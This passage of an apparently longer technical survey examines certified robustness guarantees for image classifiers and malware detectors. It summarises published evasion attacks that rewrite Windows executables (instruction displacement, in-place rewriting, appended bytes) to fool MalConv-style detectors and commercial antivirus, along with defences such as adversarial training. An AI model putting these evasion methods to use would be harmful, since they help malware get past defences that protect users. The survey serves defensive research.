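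The position paper also answers the objection that partial protection is better than none, arguing that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other security measures. It supports this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with a study of people who use certified classifiers. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for norm balls (ℓp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity) as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. That seems right, and it is compatible with the attacks above, because a classifier for such uses must withstand invisible changes, but one that does may still fail under a shadow.

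### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

Covering the two example changes above would require certified radii of at least 4 and 13.28. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing would need a σ of at least 1.05 for the smaller change and 3.5 for the larger, and accuracy on ImageNet is already poor at a σ of 1.0. Even with unlimited computation and perfect accuracy on noisy images, a large enough ball would also contain images of other classes, as already seen with MNIST digits.

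*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes excessive invariance, a failure in which an image's true class changes but the classifier's answer does not. The paper gives the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. This classifier is highly robust in the L-infinity norm because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so small changes rarely push them across the threshold. However, an attacker can add strokes in a grey just below 0.5 that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. The threshold erases these strokes before the image reaches the network, so the answer remains "1".

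To test this on real classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues needed small changes that alter which digit a person sees. For each image, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then made the original look more like that image, within the permitted distance. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. Tramèr and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the study to a larger radius and to changes made by hand. In this second study, they counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new one.

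| Change to the digit | Share of images to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The changes in the second row affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The automated figures understate what is possible because they depend on how well the program searches. At radius 0.4, the figure rises from 37% to 88% when the images are altered by hand. At that radius, the certified classifier from the first section agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered images but only 12% of those altered by hand.

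Tramèr and colleagues found that the more robust a classifier was to ordinary attacks, the more often it disagreed with people on these images. Even classifiers trained for L-infinity radii below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image data set on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. They expect the same trade-off on harder tasks once classifiers become robust enough to show it.

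No single L2 radius works for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change of size 22. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels, is a change of L2 size 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4. A ball large enough to include this brightening therefore also includes the pineapple, which the classifier would have to call a goldfinch. A ball small enough to avoid that error would leave out harmless changes in brightness.

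The same conflict arises with text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers certificates against attackers who append words to a harmful request. Adding "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions arguably makes it harmless, so a guarantee that covers every short addition can be too broad.

### Certificates for named transformations

The brightening and the pineapple are about equally far from the original, but the brightening can be described simply as adding the same number to every value. A certificate can use that description instead of a distance. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this for brightness, contrast, blur, shifts, rotation and scaling. The user names a transformation and a range, such as rotation by up to 30° either way, and the method tries to prove that the answer is the same for every setting in that range.

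For brightness, the method uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many altered copies of the photograph and takes a vote. Each copy is altered with one random number instead of 150,528. That number, b, comes from a normal distribution and sets how much the copy is brightened or darkened. Brightening by a and then by b is the same as brightening by a + b, so an attacker's change only shifts the distribution of b. The usual smoothing argument then gives a certified range of brightness changes. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, so it avoids the dimension problem of the L-infinity norm.

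Rotation is harder because a rotated pixel usually lands between the points of the image grid, and software has to fill in the grid by averaging neighbouring values. Rotating by 10° and then by 20° therefore does not give exactly the same image as rotating by 30°. Li and colleagues solve this with ordinary L2 certificates:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles across the range (556 of them in one CIFAR-10 setting).
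2. Compute a bound M such that the image at any angle in between is within L2 distance M of one of these samples.
3. Use randomized smoothing to check that every sample gets the same label with a certified radius larger than M.

If all the checks succeed, the small balls together cover every angle in the range. The norm ball is still useful here because each one only has to cover the angles between one sample and the next.

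The next table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images per data set. The last column gives the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried. That network scored 74.4% on unaltered images.

| Transformation and range on ImageNet | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, ImageNet | Undefended ImageNet network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
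| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, each ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift by up to 100 pixels | 80.8% (up to 20 pixels) | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% | 21.2% |

A 40% brightness shift has an L2 size of about 155 on an ImageNet photograph, many times larger than any radius that smoothing can certify there, yet the certified accuracy is close to the undefended network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Certifying against rotation and scaling reduces accuracy much more. Under attacks that only scale the image, the undefended network gets 49.8% right, while the certified one gets 36.4% right and is provably right on only 26.4%. Certification took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

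The ranges still have to preserve the true class, just as the radius of a ball does. A guarantee for rotations of up to 180° would force a digit classifier to give a 6 and a 9 the same label. A person can judge the limit for rotation more easily than they can choose an L2 radius.

The larger limitation is that the user has to name the transformation in advance. Proofs for rotation and for brightness do not cover both together, so Li and colleagues certify each combination on its own. They also certify some combinations with an extra arbitrary change of L2 size 0.05, to allow for an attacker who does not perform the transformation exactly. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, this extra change alters each pixel value by about a thirtieth of a grey level. None of these certificates covers the Shadow Attack, which can lighten one part of a picture and darken another in a pattern computed for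 that image.

Named transformations work well when a few numbers describe everything the attacker can do. Li and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to malware detectors if attackers can alter only a limited set of a program's features without breaking it.

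## Executable files rewritten without changing what they do

A malware writer has much more freedom than an attacker who can only brighten or rotate a photograph. Two program files can do the same thing even if nearly every byte differs, and changing a single byte can make a program do the opposite. A norm ball around a program file therefore contains many programs that behave differently and excludes most that behave the same.

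### What an executable file contains

An executable file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, often with "0x" in front, so 0x10 is 16 and 0xff is 255. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, describe the format of Windows programs, which consists of:

- headers, which state what kind of processor the program needs and how Windows should load it;
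- a section table, which lists where each section starts in the file and where its content belongs in memory;
- the sections themselves, which hold the program's instructions and data.

When someone opens the program, Windows reads the headers, copies each section to its place in memory and starts the first instruction. Some parts of the file don't affect this process. The opening header dates from DOS, the predecessor of Windows, and current versions of Windows ignore all but two of its fields. Compilers also add zeros at the end of a section so that the next section starts at a multiple of a fixed number, usually 512.

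A random change to the rest of the file usually breaks something, because an instruction takes up one or more bytes and many instructions refer to other places in the program by position. An attacker therefore needs a functional binary modification, a change to an executable file that preserves its behaviour when run. The new file does not have to resemble the old one, because people rarely judge a program by looking at its bytes.

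### MalConv

Antivirus products examine a file before it runs (static analysis), and many also watch its behaviour while it runs (dynamic analysis). Rewriting a file without changing its behaviour does not affect dynamic analysis, so the rewritten file may not get past a product that uses both. But the attacker still has to get past the static detector, which provides most of the protection on some computers.

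MalConv is a static detector that needs no features designed by experts. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, trained it on raw bytes, in sequences more than two million steps long. It classifies a file in four steps:

1. Replace each byte with a list of eight numbers, called its embedding. The network learns these numbers during training, and every occurrence of the same byte gets the same eight.
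2. Cut the file into windows of 500 bytes and apply 128 filters to each window.
3. For each filter, keep only its highest output anywhere in the file.
4. Compute from these 128 numbers the probability that the file is malicious.

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) counts a file as malicious if the detector gives it at least a 0.5 probability of being malicious. Antivirus vendors often choose a threshold at which the detector flags only 0.1% of benign files.

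The third step makes the final decision independent of where in the file a filter responded. Demetrio and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that this makes MalConv easy to fool, since added bytes can outweigh the program's own bytes wherever they are placed. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews the deeper raw-byte detectors that researchers have built since, including transformers.

### Problem space and feature space

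The problem space contains real objects, such as working programs, and the feature space contains the numbers that a classifier computes from them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) connects the two with a feature mapping φ, which turns an object z into a list of features x = φ(z).

For images the distinction hardly matters. An attacker who has computed a better set of pixel values can save them as a picture. For programs there is usually no way back from a list of features to a working file, so the attacker has to change the program itself and see which features result. Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on such an attack:

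- the attacker can use only certain transformations, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the new object must keep the relevant behaviour of the old one;
- it must look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the attack must survive any cleaning that takes place before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so Pierazzi and colleagues define sameness by a set of tests that both programs must pass.

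The attacker also cannot choose features freely. Adding a call to a system function, for instance, may require valid parameters and a link to another library, which change further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the modified program z′ has

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The side effects may help or hurt the attacker, and even a small intended δ can come with a large η.

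Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack with real objects requires a successful attack in the feature space, under constraints that real objects satisfy. A proof in the feature space can therefore protect real programs, but only if it covers every list of features that a permitted rewrite can produce. A norm ball is not guaranteed to include all of these lists.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested how well distance measures an attacker's effort on DREBIN, a detector for Android malware that records whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions or web addresses. A hardened version, Sec-SVM, spreads its decision over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The researchers added code from benign apps to malicious ones and kept the added code from running. Every modified app their tool completed evaded the detector, hardened or not, and making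 one usually took less than two minutes.

Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading the original detector, but the modified apps were similar in size, complexity and number of components, so the extra changes added little difficulty for the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring robustness with norms overestimated that of the hardened detector. The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the tool crashed, and modified apps were only checked for working behaviour in a brief automated run.

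### Close files that differ and distant files that match

Suppose a researcher divides every byte of a file by 255 and treats the results like pixel values from 0 to 1. On Intel processors, the byte 0x74 begins a short instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two values are equal, and 0x75 begins one that jumps if they are not. These bytes are 116 and 117 in decimal, so replacing one with the other moves the file by 1/255 ≈ 0.004 in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, which is the smallest possible distance between two different files of the same length.

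Changing a byte by one can reverse a decision in a program. A backup tool that deletes old files only if the copy matches the original might then delete them only if it does not match. An L-infinity certificate of radius 1/255 would guarantee that the detector gives both versions the same label. This is the excessive invariance described for MNIST digits, but here it can occur at the smallest possible radius. The same ball also contains every file made by raising or lowering any number of the original's bytes by one, and nearly all of those files would be broken.

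Demetrio and colleagues describe a modification that inserts new bytes before the first section of a Windows executable and updates the section table to match. In a 1 MiB file (1,048,576 bytes), for example, inserting 512 bytes moves the content of every section 512 bytes towards the end of the file. Windows still finds each section and loads it to the same place in memory, so the program runs as before.

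The shift puts a different byte in almost every position. If bytes were random, with all 256 values equally likely and independent of each other, the average squared difference between two of them would be

2 · (256² − 1) / (12 · 255²) ≈ 0.168.

The L2 distance between the original and the shifted content would then be about

√(1,048,576 × 0.168) ≈ 420.

Two unrelated random files of this size are also about 420 apart, so by this measure the shifted copy is no more similar to the original than random noise would be.

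Real programs contain runs of zeros and repeated patterns, so the true distance is usually smaller. But even if only 1% of positions held an unrelated byte, the distance would be about 42. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing would need a σ of at least 11, with byte values scaled to between 0 and 1.

The L-infinity norm is no more useful. Somewhere in the file, a byte near 0 will almost certainly replace one near 255, so the distance is close to 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every file of that length. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one byte sequence into another, fits this case better because the shift consists of 512 insertions and a few header changes.

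Shifting a program's content can affect MalConv even though the network ignores the position of a window. The windows are 500 bytes long, so a shift of 512 bytes also moves the content 12 bytes relative to the window boundaries, and the filters then process different 500-byte pieces of the program.

### Why bytes are categories

Byte values mostly work as labels, and their numerical order has little to do with what they do. Changing a byte from 0x74 to 0x75 is therefore unlike making a pixel slightly brighter, which leaves it looking much the same. A byte's meaning also depends on where it appears. In text, 0x74 is the letter "t" and 0x75 is "u", but inside a larger number, either may be part of an address or a quantity.

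Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, give an example of a large numerical change with no effect on what the program does. The bytes 83 c3 10 add 16 to a register, which is a small storage slot in the processor. The bytes 83 eb f0 subtract −16 from the same register, with the same result. The second byte changes by 40 and the third by 224. (The two instructions can leave different status flags behind, so the replacement is safe only if no later instruction uses those flags.)

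| Change to the file | Effect on behaviour | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x74 becomes 0x75 in a conditional jump | Reverses the condition | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| "Add 16" becomes "subtract −16" | None, if no later instruction uses the flags | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Content of a 1 MiB file moves by 512 bytes | None, if the headers match | Close to 1 | About 420 for random bytes |

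During training, MalConv can learn to embed bytes with a similar effect on its decision close together, whatever their numerical values. But a norm ball in the embedding space still doesn't match the set of rewrites that preserve what a file does.

Most points in such a ball do not correspond to any file. Demetrio and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional embedding in which byte 0 is at (1, 2) and byte 1 is at (1, 5). An attack that follows the gradient might arrive at (1, 4.5), which is not the embedding of any byte, so the attacker must round it to (1, 5). The two bytes are 3 apart, so an L2 ball of radius 2 around a file of zeros would contain no file in which a 0 becomes a 1. A ball of radius 30 would contain every file with up to 100 such changes, regardless of where they were or what they did to the program.

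The embedding also doesn't depend on context, so the distance between 0x74 and 0x75 is the same whether the change reverses a jump's condition or alters a letter in a message that nobody reads. The shift by 512 bytes still changes the embedding at almost every position.

The size of a certified radius in this space depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 would leave every classification unchanged but make every certified radius ten times larger. Two detectors with different embeddings therefore cannot be compared by their radii.

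### Rewriting the instructions

Many earlier attacks on raw-byte detectors added bytes where they would not affect the program, such as at the end of the file. A defender can often blank out those bytes before classification. Lucas and colleagues instead changed the instructions that the program executes. They adapted two families of rewriting techniques that other researchers had developed to protect software. Those techniques gave each copy of a program a different layout so that an attack on one copy would fail on another.

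In-place rewriting leaves the file size unchanged. It replaces an instruction with an equivalent one of the same length, swaps the roles of two registers, reorders instructions that do not depend on each other, or changes the order in which a function saves and restores its registers.

Displacement moves a group of instructions to a new section and puts a jump to them in their place. A second jump returns to the original code afterwards. Filler instructions with no net effect, such as changing a register and then restoring its value, take up any leftover space. An attacker can choose from a very large number of byte sequences for this filler. Lucas and colleagues limited file growth to 1%, 3% or 5%.

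Random rewrites almost never fooled a detector. With 200 random variants of each program, at most four programs out of 100 evaded any one network. The attack succeeded only when it kept the rewrites that moved the network's output towards "benign". So a detector can be reliable on typical rewrites of a program and still fail on the worst one, which a certificate would have to cover.

Lucas and colleagues attacked two raw-byte malware detectors, MalConv and AvastNet, and a public network similar to MalConv called Endgame. MalConv and AvastNet classified about 98.5% of test files correctly. At the threshold with 0.1% false alarms, MalConv detected 96% of malware and AvastNet detected 95%. For each of the three networks, Lucas and colleagues chose 100 malicious programs and ran every attack ten times on each program.

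In-place rewriting alone fooled Endgame at least once for 52% of the programs, and it did worse on the other two networks. Displacement fooled each network at least once for at least 92% of the programs, even when it enlarged them by only 1%. The strongest combination of the two families, with 5% growth, succeeded at least once on every program against MalConv and AvastNet. Of its individual attempts, 97% succeeded against MalConv and 95% against AvastNet.

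These attackers knew the network's weights. When attackers could only submit files and see the scores, displacement fooled MalConv at least once for 95% of programs, AvastNet for 92% and Endgame for 59%.

Some of the rewritten files also evaded commercial antivirus products, which the attack had not targeted. Lucas and colleagues submitted files to VirusTotal, a service that runs 68 such products. A median of 55 products detected the original malicious files, about 43 detected randomly rewritten versions, and 33 to 36 detected versions made to fool the three networks. One popular product missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack. Most malware still triggered dozens of alarms, but a computer normally runs only one antivirus product.

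There is less evidence that the programs still worked. Lucas and colleagues checked ten benign programs by hand, ran the built-in tests of a rewritten benchmarking tool, and compared the behaviour of ten malicious programs in an isolated environment before and after rewriting. All passed. In later work, the group found a bug in its software that could change some bytes twice and might have broken some programs. Fixing it did not noticeably lower the attack's success rate.

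### Defences against rewritten programs

Lucas and colleagues tried several defences, including blanking out every section without instructions. This cut the success rates of most attacks that append bytes to below 15%. Displacement with 5% file growth still succeeded against MalConv 92% of the time, because the bytes that caused the misclassification were instructions.

Another defence rewrites each program into a standard form before classifying it. Among the versions that in-place rewriting can produce, it looks for the one whose bytes come first in numerical order, as a dictionary orders words. This cut the success of in-place attacks on Endgame from 62% to 3%. However, the defender has to know which rewrites the attacker uses, and the method does not undo displacement. Removing the filler instructions would help, but an attacker can write filler that is hard for automated analysis to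 recognise as harmless.

Blanking out a random 25% of instruction bytes looked more promising. It cut attack success rates from 83–100% to 0–20%, with little loss of accuracy on the original files. The defence was less effective when the group repeated the test on its larger data set for a 2023 paper. Displacement attacks still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 86%, and the share of malware detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 56%.

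Lucas and colleagues did not test any defence with a formal guarantee. They reject such defences because these require even more computation than adversarial training and cover only changes with small L-infinity and L2 norms, unlike the changes their attack makes. The second reason is decisive, because replacing just 1% of a 512 KB file with bytes unrelated to the originals moves it an L2 distance of about 30.

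The objection about computation is less convincing. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running a network twice, whereas a single rewriting attack took several minutes to more than an hour. For malware detectors, certified training on intervals could well take less computation than adversarial training, but it would still prove robustness for a set of files that doesn't match the ones rewriting can produce.

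### Adversarial training on rewritten programs

Adversarial training does not need a norm ball, because its attacks can search any set of altered files, including rewrites that preserve what the program does. As with images, it provides no certificate, since an attack may miss the worst rewrite.

The obstacle is the time needed to make the training examples. In the 2021 experiments, rewriting one program in place took 4,424 seconds on average, or about 74 minutes. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) calculated that, at this rate, making the examples one after another for a single pass through their training data (an epoch) would take about 31 years. Each epoch has 55,000 batches with four rewritten programs per batch.

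The researchers shortened training in three ways. They limited each attack to ten passes through a program instead of 200, because the early passes account for most of an attack's effect. They also removed unnecessary computation, which cut the time for a five-pass in-place attack from 2,116 to 132 seconds. Finally, they divided the work among more than 140 workers on 13 servers, which cut the time for an epoch from several months to between one and ten days.

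For MalConv, the introduction to their paper lists these drops in attack success when the network had trained on the same kind of attack:

| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% |
| In-place rewriting | 26% | 6% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 30% |

The paper's results sections give slightly higher figures after training, 9% for displacement and 7% for in-place rewriting. The 90% for displacement is an average over the three limits on file growth. A later table by the same group lists 5%, 8% and 11% for those limits after training, so the 5% in the introduction may refer only to the smallest limit.

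Training on random rewrites lowered the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on guided attacks of the same length lowered it to 13%. Weak guided attacks were also useful for training. After training on attacks that made a single pass through each program, displacement attacks with up to 200 passes succeeded 30% of the time.

Robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. A network trained on all three attacks resisted each of them fairly well, with success rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for in-place rewriting and 21% for appended bytes. In exchange, the share of malware it detected at 0.1% false alarms fell from 96% to 91%. Lucas and colleagues then tried a set of changes that had not been part of its training, including renamed and added sections. The network still detected 49% of the modified malware on average, compared with 23% for the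 original MalConv. It had learned something general, but about half of the new variants got through. (Some of these changes occasionally broke the program, so not all of the variants would have been usable attacks.)

### Training without working programs

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GreedyBlock, a method from the same group that needs less computation and does not require the training examples to run as programs. It selects one to five blocks of bytes that strongly influence the network's decision and fills them with values that push the decision towards the wrong answer. The resulting file is usually broken, but the network is still trained to label it correctly.

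This avoids the slow analysis of instructions. During training, GreedyBlock also randomly switches off some of the network's inputs and internal values so that the network cannot rely on just a few bytes. It modifies only one file per batch to protect accuracy on ordinary files.

The next table compares the best networks from each kind of training. The displacement and appending attacks could enlarge the file by up to 5%. Computing times are the total a single worker would have needed. Those for adversarial training are estimates that count only the time spent making attacks.

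| Training | In-place attack succeeds | Displacement succeeds | Appended bytes succeed | Malware detected at 0.1% false alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | not given |
| On in-place rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| On displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| On appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| On all three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
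| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock's best network limits every attack to a success rate of 17% or less and detects as much malware as the ordinary network. It trains about 16 times faster than the network trained on all three attacks. Training still took about 258 hours, or nearly 11 days, though other networks in the study took little more than a day.

Testing is still slow. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 networks with different settings, and attacking them all took several months. An attack with up to 200 passes now took an average of 908 seconds per program for in-place rewriting and 487 for displacement, compared with the 4,424 seconds measured in 2021, so the method does not require a fixed amount of time. To save time, the group developed quick measurements that predict a network's robustness, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between predicted and measured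 values. A developer can then run the full attacks only on the most promising networks.

The 17% is probably somewhat optimistic. Lucas and colleagues picked the best of the 375 networks by its results on the same 100 malicious programs used for the table, and a network chosen this way will tend to do a little worse on new programs. They also tested only the three kinds of attack that GreedyBlock was meant to resist, and an attacker can look for other kinds.

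## Norm-bounded proofs applied to malware classifiers

A verifier needs only a network and a range for each input value, so it runs on a malware classifier as easily as on an image classifier. Researchers have obtained many proofs this way, but it is much less clear which programs they protect.

### MalBeWare

The verification competition included a malware benchmark called MalBeWare in 2025 and 2026. Its networks have about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances, proving 131 and finding counterexamples for 19. NeuralSAT solved 146, PyRAT 139, nnenum 137, CORA 97 and NNV 53.

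Neither year's report describes what the inputs represent, how large ε is or how the proposers chose the instances. Ladner and colleagues write that they had not yet obtained descriptions of some benchmarks, including MalBeWare. The 131 proofs therefore do not establish a certified accuracy of 87%.

The sizes of MalBeWare's networks strongly suggest that its inputs are 64 × 64 images of malware. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort such images into 25 families. Each image has 4,096 pixels, so a linear classifier has 4,096 × 25 weights and 25 constants, or 102,425 parameters. Adding a convolutional layer of 16 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, brings the total to about 1.54 million. Both figures match MalBeWare, and one member of the team, Taylor Johnson, also helps to organise the competition, so the benchmark probably uses these networks or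 similar ones.

If so, its proofs do not concern evasion, where malware passes as harmless, because every image in that data set comes from malware and the classifier has no "benign" class. A certificate guarantees only that a program assigned to one family stays in that family. This helps analysts, who use the family to choose countermeasures.

### Certified features and certified images

Robinette and colleagues verified classifiers for two kinds of data. The first, BODMAS, describes each of about 134,000 malicious and benign programs by 2,381 features, such as the file's size, its entropy (how random its bytes look) and whether it has a debug section. Three small networks, with 0, 4 or 16 hidden neurons, separated malicious from benign programs with 99% accuracy.

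The perturbation set allows each feature to change by the same percentage of its own range. An equal absolute change to every feature would make no sense, because some features range from 0 to 1 and others reach into the billions. The table gives the share of 100 test programs that nnenum certified at each percentage.

| Features allowed to change | Largest change, as a share of each feature's range | Certified, no hidden neurons | Certified, 16 hidden neurons |
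|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.1% | 94 / 61 / 19% | 100 / 71 / 34% |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.1% | 98 / 98 / 96% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Discrete only | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1% | 96 / 90 / 68% | 100 / 99 / 92% |
| Continuous only | 1 / 5 / 10% | 95 / 84 / 56% | 100 / 96 / 82% |

Each proof took about half a second. Because nnenum is a complete verifier and rarely needed longer, nearly all the failures must be real counterexamples in the feature space or programs that the network already misclassified. About 57 of the 100 programs were benign. A certificate for a benign program rules out changes that would make it look malicious, but few attackers want to make such changes.

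The second data set, Malimg, contains 9,339 malware images. Each byte of a file becomes one grey pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the program then shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 pixels. Robinette and colleagues chose five images from each family and allowed every pixel to change by one, two or three grey levels.

| Network | Certified at 1/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 3/255 | Average time at 3/255 |
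|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 86% | 82% | 3.7 seconds |
| 4 filters | 94% | 80% | 66% | 11 seconds |
| 16 filters | 90% | 86% | 64% | 43 seconds |

These results are again from nnenum. NNV, the team's own tool, averaged 710 seconds per image for the largest network at 3/255. If MalBeWare does use these networks, the 2025 results suggest that computation is no longer much of an obstacle.

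### From a certified point back to a file

Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567. A perturbation of 0.1% of that range lets the feature move by 0.56 in either direction. If this feature counted the libraries that a program imports, and a file imported 40, the certificate would cover values from 39.44 to 40.56. The only whole number in that interval is 40, so the certificate would not cover a program that imports even one more library.

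A one-unit change to a feature stays within the ε-ball only if the feature's range is at least 1/ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 0.1% and 10,000 for ε = 0.01%. A yes-or-no feature has a range of only 1, so adding a debug section, which flips such a feature, takes the program outside the ball at every ε in the table.

The certificate covers much larger changes to other features. The group that includes file size has ranges of up to 4 billion, and 0.01% of that is 400,000. The same certificate can therefore cover a file growing by hundreds of kilobytes but not the addition of a single library. The ranges also depend on the most extreme files in the data set, so one enormous program can widen the ball around all the others.

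The features of a real file must also be consistent with each other. If 256 features record the share of bytes with each value from 0 to 255, those shares must add up to 1. The ball contains points where all the shares increase together, and no file has those values.

For images, whether an edit stays inside a certified ball depends on how the software shrinks the picture. Suppose it lays out a 1 MiB file in rows of 1,024 bytes and averages each 16 × 16 patch into one pixel. Replacing "add 16" with "subtract −16", the example from the previous section, raises two bytes by a total of 264. Averaged over the 256 bytes of a patch, this makes the pixel 1.03 levels brighter, which is just outside the ball of radius 1/255 but inside the ball of radius 2/255. Three such replacements in the same patch make the pixel 3.09 levels brighter, which is outside even the largest ball.

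Changes to the file's layout have a much larger effect. Inserting 512 bytes before the first section moves everything after them by half a row, so each pixel there now shows what used to be 32 pixels away. Pixel values stay within three grey levels of the originals only where the file is nearly uniform. Appending bytes also affects the whole picture. If the file grows by 5%, the original content shrinks into the top 61 of the 64 rows, and most of it moves slightly.

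It is harder to tell whether a working program exists at a given point inside the ball. To make every pixel one level brighter, an attacker would have to add a total of 256 to the bytes in every patch, including patches full of instructions. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that many points in their balls have no meaning for a real file. They expect some to be meaningful but construct no programs to show this.

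### Points without programs, programs without proofs

The ball can therefore differ from the set of possible rewrites in two ways, with very different consequences.

A successful proof is valid for every program inside the norm ball, even if the ball also contains points that no program reaches. But those points can make proofs fail unnecessarily, on counterexamples that correspond to no file. The BODMAS results suggest that this happens often. At 0.1%, the 16-hidden-neuron network's classification stayed the same for only 34 of 100 programs when all features could change, but for all 100 when only the discrete and continuous features could. The paper lists 39 such features. Most of the others are hashes and categories, where a tiny fractional change usually means nothing.

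If the ball leaves out programs that an attacker can write, a successful proof gives no protection against them. This is the more serious error, and a high certified share does not reveal it. The perfect score on 39 features assumes that every other feature stays fixed, but an attacker who adds a library changes the hashed library names as well as the count. The hashed names are side-effect features of the kind that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

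Enlarging the ball to include the missing programs also adds more points without programs, which may cost the detector accuracy for no benefit.

### Stretching the ball

The BODMAS experiments use a non-uniform ball, in which feature i may move by at most ε·rᵢ, where rᵢ is the feature's range. A developer can choose other widths, such as a large one for file size and zero for processor type if the attacker cannot change it.

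Randomized smoothing allows the same adjustment. If the noise on feature i has standard deviation σ·sᵢ, dividing each feature by its sᵢ turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing. A certificate of radius R then covers every change δ with

(δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δₙ/sₙ)² < R².

This set is an ellipsoid, long along features with a large sᵢ. It can fit much better than a round ball, but it still contains points with a fractional number of libraries. It is also symmetric, although attackers can usually add things to a program more easily than remove them. Detectors with monotone features use this asymmetry directly.

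### Grouped feature smoothing

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, claim a certificate against programs that rewrite their own code. Their detector also uses 2,381 features, which they divide into groups of about 50. It classifies a program in four steps:

1. Make 50 copies of its feature list and, in each copy, set a random 20% of the groups to zero.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups.
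3. Classify each copy with a set of decision trees and return the majority answer.
4. Compute a lower bound p on the majority's true share, and from it the L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Even if all 50 copies get the same answer, R is only about 0.3 (the paper's experiments partly use milder settings). The paper describes no rescaling of the features. Without rescaling, changing any count by one exceeds a radius below 1, so the claimed ball excludes every program with an extra library or section.

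The smoothing theorem does not support even this radius, because it requires noise on every feature. Suppose the base classifier outputs "malicious" whenever one particular feature is at least 1, and a program has that feature at exactly 1. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies (80% keep its group, and 90% of those add no noise to it), and all of these vote "malicious". Another 8% add noise to it, and half of those also vote "malicious", for a total of 76%. If an attacker lowers the feature to 0.999, the 72% all switch to "benign" and the majority changes. Yet with 38 of 50 votes for "malicious", the formula gives the original program a radius of more than 0.02, which is more than twenty times the size of this change. Decision trees consist of thresholds of this kind, so such a base classifier is plausible.

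Giri and colleagues also look for the largest σ at which p stays above one half. That σ does not give the largest radius, because Φ⁻¹(p) approaches zero as p approaches one half.

Their tests on rewritten programs are therefore purely empirical. They ran malware through PyMetaEngine, which rewrites a program's instructions while keeping its behaviour, and measured how much of the rewritten malware each detector still caught. The table also gives results after they added artificial noise to the rewritten programs' features.

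| Test | Ordinary detector catches | Smoothed detector catches |
|---|---|---|
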